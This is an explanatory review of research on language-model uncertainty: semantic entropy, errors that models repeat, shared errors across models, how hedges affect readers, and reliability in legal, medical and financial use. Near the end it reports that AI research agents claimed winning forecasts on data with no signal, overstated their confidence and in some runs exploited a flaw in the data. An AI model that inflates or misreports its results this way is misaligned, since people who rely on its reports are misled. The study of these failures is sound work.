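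Entropy also gives a single score for the whole question. That score is 0.80 whether a person received 16 March or 23 March, although nine of the ten replies contradict the first date and only three contradict the second. The share of reruns that agree with an answer is more informative to the person who received it.

Long replies need another step because they contain many claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests each claim against 25 new answers to the same prompt. A program labels each new answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and then calculates the entropy of those labels. If all 25 answers contradict the claim, the labels are identical, so their entropy is zero and the measure does not flag the claim.

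*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Farquhar and colleagues showed that semantic entropy could detect confabulations, a subset of hallucinations, and that it also worked on unfamiliar questions. Confabulations are arbitrary errors, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, because it measures disagreement between answers.

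More recent results vary a good deal. *BEACON* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, where guessing would score 0.5. A combination of 31 signals, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825. The 0.825 came from the best run, so the comparison somewhat overstates the combination's advantage, but the gap is large.

The other drawback is the extra computation. According to *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), semantic entropy always requires several answers, so ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. The paper describes a less demanding alternative, token-level entropy, which measures how widely the model's probabilities spread over possible next tokens. If the provider hides those probabilities, a separate open-weight model can estimate them for the finished text, although the result then partly reflects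 that model's own uncertainty. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed a probe that estimates semantic entropy from the model's activations without repeated sampling. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses probes to look for invented names and other entities in long replies, with semantic entropy as one of the baselines.

None of the simple signals is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested three of them on GPT-4.1 mini, using 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement between repeated answers had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to its answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could easily be chance. Combining the three signals didn't improve the correlation, but it cut the expected calibration error (ECE)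 from at least 0.30 to 0.13.

### When every answer agrees

Wrong answers would have to vary from run to run for agreement among repeated answers to show that they are right.

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions, each with two plausible answers. It has learned the right answer to 70 and the wrong answer to 10, and it guesses evenly on the other 20. A single answer is right 80% of the time. When repeated answers all agree, they are right 83% of the time for two answers, 85% for three and 87.5% for ten. More repetitions would not raise that figure, because by then almost every guessed question has produced conflicting answers, and the remaining errors come from the 10 wrong answers the model learned. Agreement is therefore good evidence that the model isn't guessing, but not that what it learned is correct.

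Majority voting, often called self-consistency, has the same limit. It takes the most common answer from several runs. A date that comes up 66.5% of the time will win a majority of 11 runs about 88% of the time, whether it is the right date or the wrong one from the old rule.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same error. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly at temperature zero and asked each one 15 more times at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, repeating a question therefore catches a smaller share of their remaining errors, at least in these two families.

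The team then tested several ways of detecting errors in four of the models, on trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
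| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy's low scores follow almost entirely from the definition of a self-consistent error. An error counts as self-consistent only if the samples show no disagreement, so its entropy on those samples is zero, and no correct answer can have lower entropy. The other rows are more informative because nothing in the definition forces those methods to fail. The probes still worked fairly well, which suggests that some trace of the error remains in the activations even when the answers never vary. However, these probes had learned from correct answers to the same set of questions. Probes trained on one set and tested on the other scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on self-consistent errors.

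The table also suggests that the weak result in *BEACON* could be due to a high share of self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that vary and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. If two thirds of the errors in a test were self-consistent, the overall score would be about 0.60. A detector's published score may therefore depend as much on the mix of errors in the test as on the detector.

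Ding measured how trustworthy agreement between repeated answers is on harder questions. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question at temperature 1. The figures below are for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The last column is calculated from the published figures and is approximate.

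| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer right on those | Majority answer right on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 35% |

For every model, answers with high agreement were right more often than the rest. But GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, had high agreement most often, and its answers were still wrong on 48% of those questions. Software that accepted any answer with 80% agreement would have let these errors through. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for everyone who ran them, even though people had written their own prompts. Only two or three people ran each question on average, so other prompts might have worked.

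Ding shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement that looked like confidence came from a tendency to choose certain positions in the list, regardless of the science. A tester can detect this by changing the order between runs. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7 from 2026, found similar overconfidence in the strongest of the three.

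Results differ on easy questions. The five leading models in Humanity's First Exam got 100% on the lenient measure, so they didn't lose points by getting the same question wrong every time. Asking again is a much better check on slips, such as miscounting mugs, than on outdated knowledge. A model that makes a slip will often answer differently on the next attempt, but it can get a rule wrong every time if the rule changed after most of its training text was written.

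A low temperature can also make answers agree, which hides the model's uncertainty. With the tribunal scores from the first example, ten runs would all give the same date 1.7% of the time at temperature 1 and 24% of the time at 0.5. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy of the date probabilities from 0.83 to 0.44.

Some errors that Tan and colleagues classed as self-consistent might also have varied at a temperature higher than their setting of 0.5. If a wrong date had a probability of 66.5% at temperature 1, it would appear in all 15 samples only 0.2% of the time at that temperature, but 12% of the time at 0.5. Ding sampled at temperature 1 and still found many repeated errors, so a low temperature can't be the whole explanation for them.

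### Asking a different model

A user who suspects a learned mistake might ask a model from another company, but this helps only to the extent that the second model makes different mistakes. In the example of 100 questions, the first model gave ten matching answers on 80 of them, and was right on 70 and wrong on 10. Suppose a second model agrees with 60 of the 70 right answers. If it repeats only one of the 10 wrong answers, an answer that both models give is right 98% of the time. If it repeats six, that falls to 91%.

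Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on a public leaderboard and found that, when two models were both wrong, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict. In a second collection of 71 models, 97.5% of pairs did so. Models from the same developer, or with similar designs and sizes, agreed more often, as did more accurate models.

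These figures have different denominators. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions where the first model was consistently wrong, including those the second model got right. The other study's figure is a share of only the questions that both models got wrong. If the second model also gets a fifth of the first model's errors wrong, and half of those wrong answers match the first model's, the overlap is 10% by the first measure and 50% by the second. The question format also matters, because two models are more likely to choose the same wrong option from a list than to write the same wrong answer in free text.

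Random choice is also a weak baseline, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible and two students who had never met might choose the same one. In an exploratory analysis, Ding used a stricter baseline that preserved each model's overall pattern of answers. The two smaller pairs of GPT and Claude models still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted.

Many models can also agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 tested models got wrong. Each question had ten options. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option on each question. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. On some questions, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer. The answer key may be mistaken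 on a few of these questions, in which case the models may have agreed on the correct answer.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their votes were independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of AI judge panels titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By a standard formula, if every pair of n votes has a correlation of r, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes would. Nine votes are equivalent to two independent ones when r is about 0.44.

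A second model can also help less directly. For the last row of their table, Tan and colleagues showed the first model's answer to a second model and combined a probe of the second model's activations with the first model's own probe. In one comparison, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845 with a second model of three billion parameters from another family, and to 0.879 with one of 70 billion. The method requires access to the second model's internals, but the first can be a hosted model if only the second model's probe is used. With the 70-billion-parameter model, that probe alone scored 0.874.

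Most models have probably learned about the tribunal deadline from many of the same web pages. If those pages are out of date, models from two companies may each give 30 March ten times.

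## How people read a model's confidence

Most people read one reply and judge from its wording how far to trust it. Someone who reads "The last day to file is 23 March" may feel almost certain of the date, even though, with the scores from the first example, the model would give that date in only about two runs out of three.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is how much less closely readers' confidence matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is how much less reliably readers' confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

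### What a plain answer does to its reader

The study had 301 participants and used answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the team had calculated from token probabilities.

Readers of ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. These readers were also barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic did no better than those who didn't. With GPT-3.5, both groups had a calibration error of about 29 points.

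The team chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to better results may have expected higher accuracy, which could explain some of the overestimate, but not why they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

Longer explanations made readers more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling which were correct. Readers' AUROC, a measure of this ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 for the longest explanations and 0.57 for replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

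Seeing a model's answer can also make people less willing to admit they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so relying on it was not a sensible way to save effort.

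In one of the five experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. When the advice appeared unprompted, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Across the groups with no money at stake, the share of right answers dropped from 27.5% to 9.2%.

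Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for saying "I don't know". The published rates imply that they lost about half a cent per question without AI and six cents with it.

Stronger models often answered most of these film questions correctly, and when a model is reliable, it can be reasonable for people to stop saying "I don't know". The experiments tested what happens when the model is wrong but didn't measure how often it is wrong. They also didn't vary how sure the advice sounded, and hedged advice might have kept more people from guessing.

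### Putting doubt into the words

Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with each step. They then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, and both gaps narrowed for all three models. This was a simulation, though, because no reader received a whole series of matched answers and had the chance to learn that the hedges were informative.

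Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They generally lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. The AI answered half of the questions correctly. For two groups, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

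| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. Even with these hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI, nearly all of whom searched the web. However, the AI was wrong half the time, and people using a more accurate one would probably have done better than the searchers.

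Part of the benefit came from answers without a hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging, 43.6% of participants' answers were still right in the group that saw first-person hedges elsewhere, against 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing an occasional "I'm not sure" may have made people check everything more carefully. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave them out.

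### Hedges that follow the model's doubt

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random. In a real product, a hedge should appear where the model has doubts and nowhere else. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call this faithfulness and score each claim as

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. Confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. In the earlier example of ten runs, seven gave 23 March and two gave 30 March. A flat "23 March" has a decisiveness of about 1 and a confidence of 0.7, so it scores 0.7. "Probably 23 March" scores 1 if readers take "probably" to mean 70%, because its decisiveness then matches its confidence. A flat "30 March" scores 0.2. Hedging more than the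 repeated answers justify also lowers the score.

A faithful answer can still be wrong. If a model has learned the old rule and gives 30 March every time, it gets a faithfulness score of 1, the maximum, for stating that date without hedging. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small DeepSeek-R1 model was right 6% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam. The average decisiveness of its working text was 0.68, close to its internal confidence, which was between 0.65 and 0.73 depending on the measure. On average, the wording reflected the model's confidence fairly well, but that confidence was much too high for its accuracy.

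Yona and colleagues score a model on a whole test by giving every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Without special instructions, the GPT and Gemini models they tested scored 0.52 to 0.57. They then tried two prompts that asked the models to hedge when uncertain. Only two of the 20 results were above 0.60, and the best was 0.70.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Simple requests to express uncertainty again helped modestly. Longer system prompts worked better, improving faithfulness by up to 61%. They described the model as keenly aware of its own certainty and gave examples of hedging phrases. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request 83% of the time. On one set of obscure factual questions, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score rose from 0.57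 to 0.75.

That last figure doesn't show whether a model hedges more when it is less confident. A model that worded every answer as if it were 50% sure would also score 0.75, because the gap between its wording and its true confidence would range evenly from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. A correlation between wording and confidence would show whether the two move together. With the simple requests, that correlation was weak or absent in 14 of the 16 models when Liu and colleagues compared averages across the sets of questions.

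Gani and colleagues found that the prompts also mostly failed to help models that reason before answering. Training models to reason didn't make their wording more faithful either. QwQ-32B scored better than the small DeepSeek model when the team measured internal confidence by repeated sampling (0.67 against 0.66), but worse when they used token probabilities (0.76 against 0.78).

### What readers take "likely" to mean

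Even a hedge that accurately reflects a model's confidence can mislead readers if they take the phrase to mean something else. Some organizations therefore tie such phrases to fixed probability ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and US intelligence analysts each have their own scale.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
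| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

An intelligence analyst would call a claim with a 60% chance of being true "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Readers who have never seen either profession's scale differ more in how they interpret such phrases. In a 2014 study across 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that the public read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

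Small changes in a chatbot's phrasing also seem to affect whether people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) simulated a trivia game and recorded how often people relied on answers with different openings. The rates were 96% for "I am certain it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "fairly" and "pretty" may be only four people. The drop to 4% is far too large to be chance. If a model is 70% sure but opens with "I'm not sure, maybe", most people would discard an answer that is probably right.

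### One answer in four forms

A model that gives 23 March in seven runs out of ten could express its doubt in several ways:

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Original | The last day to file is 23 March. |
| Number | The last day to file is 23 March. I am about 70% confident in that date. |
| Graded phrase | The last day to file is likely to be 23 March. |
| Blanket disclaimer | The last day to file is 23 March. AI can make mistakes. |
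| Reason for doubt | The last day to file is 23 March if the 21-day limit applies to your letter. The limit used to be 28 days, and I'm not sure when it changed. The tribunal's office can confirm which applies. |

A number is the most precise way to show confidence, and it lets readers choose how low it must be before they check the reply. But people disagree about what it measures. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the reply was right. Others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. The number also has to be well calibrated, and a model's stated confidence often isn't.

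"Likely" reads more naturally than a percentage but is vaguer. Adding a range, as in "likely (55–80%)", would combine the two but make the sentence slightly clumsy.

Chatbots already use disclaimers. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* quotes "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and "Gemini may display inaccurate info." These notices are true, but they are the same under every reply, however uncertain the model is.

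Only a stated reason tells the person what to check and where. But it makes the reply longer, and in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, length alone raised people's confidence. The model may also generate a plausible reason that has little to do with why its answers vary. Adding sources carries a similar risk, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the claim. For a question about a deadline, a short reason with a graded phrase is probably best, because the person can check the date with one phone call.

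### Do readers ignore hedges, or heed them too much?

One objection to hedging is that people ignore it. Warren and colleagues tested percentages, labels, wording and sources on 5,151 people, with questions about gardening, math and medicine. These had only a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed. The effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, but by then they no longer needed a confidence rating. Participants were skeptical of medical answers whatever the label.

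Whether people check a chatbot's answers also depends on habit. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some people always fact-checked the answers and others never did. A warm tone made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

Some displays of doubt can backfire. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them spot errors. When the display showed uncertainty about the relations between parts of the answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because they felt the display had already checked the answer. Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its design guidance for AI products, but advises developers to test them on their actual users because such hedges can backfire.

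The opposite objection is that hedges put people off good answers. Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the cost. The table shows how often people in the two hedged groups answered correctly:

| Hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

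A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. It therefore improves accuracy overall only if the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong (3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4)). For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions, so they could be far off.

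If these estimates are roughly right, it is a mistake for an accurate model to hedge every answer. If a model gave 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones and hedged all 100 in the first person, readers would lose about 2.7 right answers and gain 0.8. If it hedged only its 20 most doubtful answers, and seven of those were wrong, readers would gain about 0.6 and lose 0.4. That net gain is small unless wrong answers are especially harmful.

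Withholding doubtful answers would lose more useful information than hedging them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. If the model hedges instead, the reader still gets the answer and can decide whether to check it.

A hedge seems more likely to improve a reader's decision when the reader has some way to find a better answer. In the exam experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers became better at recognizing doubtful answers but had little knowledge of their own to replace them with. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and the group that saw first-person hedges gave more correct answers. The person with the tribunal letter can phone the office, but the reply has to give them a reason to.

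## Evidence from law, medicine, finance and research

The measurements so far come mostly from test questions with short, known answers. Professional work includes harder questions, such as which side should win an appeal or how soon a patient should see a doctor. In these fields, differences between runs matter when they would change a decision.

### Legal questions that divided the judges

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one of three judges dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would not recognize it. Three models then chose the winner of each case 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0%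 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. All three models date from 2024, so these percentages may not apply to current models.

In the school math tests by Xin and colleagues, also at temperature zero, at most 2.5% of final answers changed. The legal questions were designed to be close, the models reasoned at length before choosing, and a question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed. Even if the answers to every unstable question had split ten to ten, two random runs of GPT-4o would have disagreed on only 23% of the 500 questions.

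A legal expert compared opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in them. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments, much as the judges had. Someone who asks once therefore gets a competent opinion for one side, with no sign that asking again might produce the opposite answer.

The most stable model was not noticeably better at predicting the courts. Claude agreed with the actual decision 52.9% of the time, GPT-4o 53.9% and Gemini 46.4%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that Claude and GPT-4o beat chance, with a margin of error of about one point. But they calculated that margin as if the 20 answers to each question were independent. For 500 questions, it should be closer to four points, so none of the three models clearly differed from chance. The models agreed with each other between 70% and 79% of the time, perhaps because the summaries leaned toward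 one side. A lawyer who asked a second model to confirm the first one's answer would therefore usually have got confirmation, regardless of how the court had ruled.

Run-to-run variation can distort comparisons between models and people. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from 50 tax judgments twice. It found 78 issues in the first run and 83 in the second, but a tax-law expert could match only 63 between the two runs. For the authorities cited under each issue, the two runs differed from each other as much as the model differed from human annotators. With only one run, a researcher might have attributed that whole gap to the model's poor legal skill.

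Models also repeat errors in legal work. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label 30 items in ten contracts, 12 times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled 21 items correctly every time. A small Qwen model did so for 17 and gave two others the same wrong label all 12 times.

### Invented cases in court

Commercial legal research tools search a collection of legal documents before answering, and some vendors advertised that this prevented invented citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 alone. The products have since changed, so these rates are a historical baseline, although UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quoted them in June 2026.

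Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a case that doesn't exist. It listed about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill (2026).

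The total tripled in less than ten months, but the database grew by about five decisions a day both before and after May. Additions can include older decisions that someone found late, so the database's growth only roughly tracks how quickly courts were issuing such decisions.

The database is better evidence of who gets caught and what happens to them. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the May copy, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. The consequences ranged from a warning to a $17,200 penalty. Three entries listed a commercial legal research product as the source. An arbitrator also relied on invented authorities, and a Quebec court annulled the award for that reason.

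These numbers can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI. If twice as many people used it and each was half as likely to file an invented case, the count would stay the same. The database also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, those that a lawyer removed before filing, and most allegations that no court confirmed. Most entries list the AI tool only as "implied", so they can't show which tools are worst.

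### How soon to see a doctor

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, separated changes of wording from changes of recommendation. They sorted every reply into emergency care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. The 45 cases came from people who had described their symptoms online, and two physicians had agreed on the right advice for each. The team gave every case to 22 ChatGPT models ten times, at temperature 1. Some of the results show how little consistency had to do with accuracy:

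| Model | Right | Agreement between runs (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% | 0.84 |
| o1-mini | 74% | 0.69 |
| o4-mini-high | 69% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 44% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 52% | 0.85 |

Kappa is 1 when runs always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

GPT-5.2 usually repeated its advice, but it was wrong almost half the time. In all but one of its 217 errors, it recommended more urgent care than the physicians thought necessary. The newer o4-mini-high was less consistent than GPT-3.5, partly because it got hard cases right some of the time. It gave right advice in some runs and wrong advice in others on 20 of the 45 cases, compared with five for GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 was wrong in every run on 22 cases, compared with four for o4-mini-high.

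Kopka and colleagues tried combining the ten answers to make use of the variation. Taking the majority answer didn't help. Taking the least urgent recommendation raised accuracy by an average of four points, because most errors were overcautious. Adopting that rule on this evidence would be dangerous, since only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. GPT-5 with reasoning underestimated the urgency of one of them in three of ten runs, and the rule would have made that error the final advice.

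A test with more emergencies found the opposite error. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each under 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health recognized classic emergencies such as stroke, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. For some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

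Remarks by family or friends also affected the advice. When they played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times higher, and most changes were toward less urgent care. If the advice would otherwise have changed 10% of the time, it would now change 57% of the time, with a margin of error from 29% to 80%. Some change could be justified, because a relative may know something useful, but a nurse would also know that families sometimes underestimate an illness.

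Rewording a case can accidentally change its medical meaning. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) therefore looks only at cases in which most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite. On these cases, the physicians' performance changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the models' performance fell substantially. Selecting cases this way was bound to make physicians look stable, but it also makes it harder to argue that the models were responding to an important medical difference.

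Average scores can hide much of this inconsistency. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, GPT-5.1 ranked in the middle on 54 medical cases, each run three times, but its scores for the same case varied about twice as much as those of the next least consistent model. On one case, its scores differed by 11 points out of 15. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study of preparation for knee surgery, three runs had similar average scores, but any two disagreed on about 14 to 20 of 408 labels.

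In June 2026, the Irish Times column *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported that a fifth of chatbot answers in a test were "highly problematic". That figure matches a *BMJ Open* study described in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025. They rated another 30% of the answers somewhat problematic. The answers consistently sounded certain, and the chatbots refused to answer only twice in 250 attempts.

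The questions covered subjects prone to misinformation, such as stem cells and nutrition, and the researchers worded them to push the chatbots toward bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The test is good evidence that chatbots can sound sure while giving harmful advice, but one in five is not the rate an ordinary patient should expect, particularly from models released since.

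### What counts as a wrong financial answer

*Artificial Authority* (Saturn, 2026) led to a similar headline in September 2026, when it found that chatbots failed 57% of financial questions. Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it has some interest in showing that general chatbots fall short. The company ran 121 questions five times on each of 18 models and left one retired model out of the average, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026).

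An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs eight items, even a model that includes each one 90% of the time, independently, will pass only 43% of the time, the same as the average in the study. About 56% of the failures were incomplete answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance 2.3%, or about 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers.

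An omission can still be expensive, for instance if the chatbot leaves out the deadline for claiming a tax allowance. But someone who reads that chatbots are "wrong" 57% of the time will probably imagine false statements. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, judges the advice much more favourably by asking whether it points people in a sensible direction, such as saving more and diversifying. But the advice varied with how people wrote their prompts, which was related to their gender, financial literacy and experience with language models.

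Saturn ran each question five times, but the published summaries give only averages, not how often a model passed in one run and failed in the next. Chang Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured this directly on a task from financial research. Liu gave AI agents 700 months of simulated market returns and eight possible predictors, and asked whether they could build a forecast that beat the historical average. Liu knew the right conclusion because he had created the data.

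| Result | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a winning forecast when no predictor worked | 34% | 16% | 44% |
| All three runs agreed, on 20 such datasets | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Reported a winning forecast after a skeptical sentence | 32% | 19% | 34% |
| Reported a winning forecast after an optimistic sentence | 61% | 59% | 87% |
| Average stated chance of winning, when positive | 59% | 69% | 66% |
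| Forecasts that then won | 41% | 48% | 35% |

A standard statistical test falsely detected a signal in 8% of the datasets that had none, far less often than the agents did. The agents also overstated their chances by 18 to 31 percentage points.

The added sentence said either that earlier research had found a real pattern or that the approach was very unlikely to work. An analyst who hears of good earlier evidence may reasonably ask for less new evidence. But a reader who treats the agent's report as independent confirmation of that research will count the same evidence twice. (The sentence experiment used separate data with a flaw that some agents exploited. Under the least favorable treatment of those runs, Terra's gap was still 42 points.)

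Liu then told the agents to report success only if their result was significant at the 5% level after allowing for everything they had tried. False alarms dropped to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more of the real but weak predictors. Sol's detection rate for these fell from 59% to 6%, and Opus's fell from 74% to 45%. The instruction made the agents more cautious but not clearly better at telling real predictors from chance patterns.

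Some financial tasks are much more repeatable. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance came from differences between the responses. The remaining 4% came from differences between repeated forecasts for the same response, and it corresponds to a typical deviation of about a fifth of the overall spread (the square root of 0.04 is 0.2). This variation hardly matters when thousands of forecasts are averaged, but it might matter to a manager who wants only one.

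### When labels decide a statistical result

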